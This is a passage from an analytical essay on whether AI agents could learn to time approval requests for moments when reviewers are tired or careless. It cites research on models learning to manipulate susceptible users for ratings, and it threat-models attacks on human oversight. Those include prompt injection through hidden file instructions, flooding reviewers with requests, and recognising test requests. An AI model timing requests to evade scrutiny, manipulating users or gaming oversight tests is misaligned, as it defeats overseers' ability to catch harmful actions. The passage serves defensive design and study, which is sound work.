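In the first row, the system gains only half a percentage point. It would need roughly 15,000 requests at each kind of moment to detect this difference reliably. One developer will never answer that many, but a company that trains a model on all its users' answers could collect them quickly. The gain is much larger if she is more lenient with every request at weak moments. In the last row, she refuses more harmless requests when she is tired or irritated, so the incentive reverses and the system gains by asking when she reviews carefully.

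### Whether the premises hold

*The system has access to the estimate.* A designer can easily withhold the estimate, but the system may not need it. The time of day, the speed of recent answers and the number of earlier requests could all reveal something about the reviewer. In the records that Yu and colleagues studied, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, so a count of earlier reviews predicts some of the variation. The count would mislead a system about many reviewers, though, because approval rose with experience for only 65% of those whose trend could be estimated.

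Language models can learn to pick out susceptible people from text alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Although nobody had told it to manipulate anyone, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in therapy-like conversations when doing so earned good ratings. When only 2% of users rewarded this behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

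This is the closest experimental evidence for the argument, but another language model played the users, whose backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent. The trained model also targeted particular people rather than particular moments. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that a model would learn as readily from a note that a reviewer has answered 200 requests since lunch.

*The system controls the timing.* *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval mechanisms of many agent products. Some products ask before every action, some follow rules the user has written, and some ask when the agent requests wider permissions. In the first two cases, the agent can't attempt the deletion without triggering a request. But it may still choose the order of its work, and therefore whether the request arrives at eleven in the morning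 or seven in the evening. Designers who let an agent decide when to ask, for efficiency, give it even more control over the timing.

*Training rewards approval.* *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argued that systems trained on human feedback probably have an incentive to win approval by any means, unless something constrains them. Companies now train on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours using signals from users' responses. Cursor had already used the technique for Tab, which suggests code as people type. The adaptive delay in the code-suggestion trial also adjusted to users' acceptance of suggestions.

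A reward can affect when a deployed agent turns to a person, as happened with the coding model Composer. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The company noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. The faulty reward made Composer ask too many questions, but it did not lead the model to ask them at moments when people were careless.

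Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect, because they are trying to get work done and notice when they can't. That protection is weaker for approval requests. A developer who overlooks the harm in a deletion won't complain until the invoices fail, whereas Composer typically receives its feedback within an hour.

Removing approval from the reward may not be enough either, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks still benefits from approvals, since a refusal can keep it from finishing. All the premises are therefore realistic, but none of these studies shows an agent learning to time its approval requests for moments when the reviewer's scrutiny is weak.

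### The outsider

An outsider who wants the agent to delete or copy the company's records could hide instructions in a file that the agent reads. If the agent follows them and proposes the action, only the developer's refusal would prevent it.

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat human oversight as a target of attack. The team, which includes staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applies threat modelling, a standard method for finding weaknesses in software. They first map how data move between users, the AI system, the people overseeing it, their managers and outside advisers, and mark each point where one party has more power than the next. They then list what needs protection, including passwords, user data and the conditions for effective oversight, such as the overseer's self-control. Finally, they work through six kinds of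 threat and suggest defences.

The table applies their six categories to a timed request for the deletion.

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | Someone approves the deletion with the developer's login |
| Tampering | Someone alters the estimate so that she seems ready |
| Repudiation (acting without leaving a reliable record) | Someone erases the log of why the request arrived when it did |
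| Information disclosure | An outsider learns at what times she reviews badly |
| Denial of service | A flood of requests uses up her attention |
| Elevation of privilege | The agent gains control over the timing of its own requests |

State estimates make information disclosure more serious because they create a record of when the developer's attention is weak. Encryption, one of the defences that Ditz and colleagues recommend, protects this record in storage and in transit, but it doesn't stop an outsider from inferring the same information from how quickly she answers.

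Ditz and colleagues discuss denial of service mainly as a flood of network traffic, which monitoring and filtering can reduce. A flood of approval requests may pass these filters because each request is harmless and comes from the company's own agent. In the *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulation, escalating fewer routine actions roughly doubled the number of filler requests an attacker needed before the reviewer began to miss the malicious request.

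Their other defences include intrusion detection, training staff to resist pressure and bribery, and hiring people to simulate attacks. They call the list a minimum and leave it to each organisation to estimate how likely and how damaging each threat is. They did not test how well the defences work.

### Safeguards

The designer can have the agent submit its requests to a separate scheduler, which gains nothing from approvals and decides when the reviewer sees them.

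*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to training. Normally an agent receives feedback only on the action it takes, so it can get a good score for an action that corrupts the feedback. In decoupled approval, the agent chooses the action it asks about independently of the one it carries out. Requests for feedback on tampering then don't systematically coincide with the tampering itself, so training doesn't reinforce it. An approval request has to concern the action the agent is about to take, so the request and the action can't be independent in the same way. But a scheduler can choose when to send the request without regard to what the agent would gain.

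The agent still decides when to submit a request and how to describe it. If the scheduler can hold requests for at most ten minutes, an agent that submits one late in the evening will still reach a tired developer. The scheduler can also develop the same fault as the agent if the employer tunes it to get more requests answered.

Keeping the estimate of the developer's attention from the agent removes the easiest way to find moments when she is less attentive, and it also protects her privacy. The agent can still infer these moments from the timing of her answers. The software could hide that timing by passing on each answer a fixed time after the request, but the agent would wait longer.

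Sending a share of requests at random times gives little direct protection. If a fifth of requests arrive at random and the rest arrive when reviewers are least likely to catch harmful ones, the detection rate rises only from 0.30 to about 0.35. Random timing is mainly useful as a comparison. If reviewers catch a larger share of harmful requests at random times than at the chosen ones, something is wrong with the timing.

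Real harmful requests are too rare for a company to compare detection rates at random and chosen moments, so it needs to seed test requests with known faults. To distinguish a detection rate of 57% from one of 30%, it would need about 50 tests at random moments and 50 at chosen ones. Ten developers who each received one test a day could complete these in two working weeks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends tests of this kind.

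The tests at chosen moments must go through the same scheduling as real requests. If all the tests arrived at random moments while the real requests arrived at reviewers' weakest moments, the company would measure 57% when the true rate was 30%. A scheduler that could recognise tests, and whose reward depended on them, might learn to produce this gap. A developer whose manager scores her on the tests may also learn to recognise them and review only those carefully.

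Testing also works better than relying on the agent's training. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training of their manipulative models, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the models scored better on safety evaluations. Filtering out bad conversations with a second model helped somewhat more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A cap on requests prevents agents from flooding the developer, but the right cap is hard to set, partly because productive agents may ask more often. In a numerical example by Wang and colleagues, the probability that an agent would use a person's answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent was given other useful work.

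A cap doesn't control when the permitted requests arrive. An agent that sends three requests a day can fit them all into the developer's worst hour more easily than one that sends 60. An attacker could also use up the cap with harmless requests. Because an unanswered request must never count as approval, the bookings table would stay safe, but the agent's legitimate work would stop.
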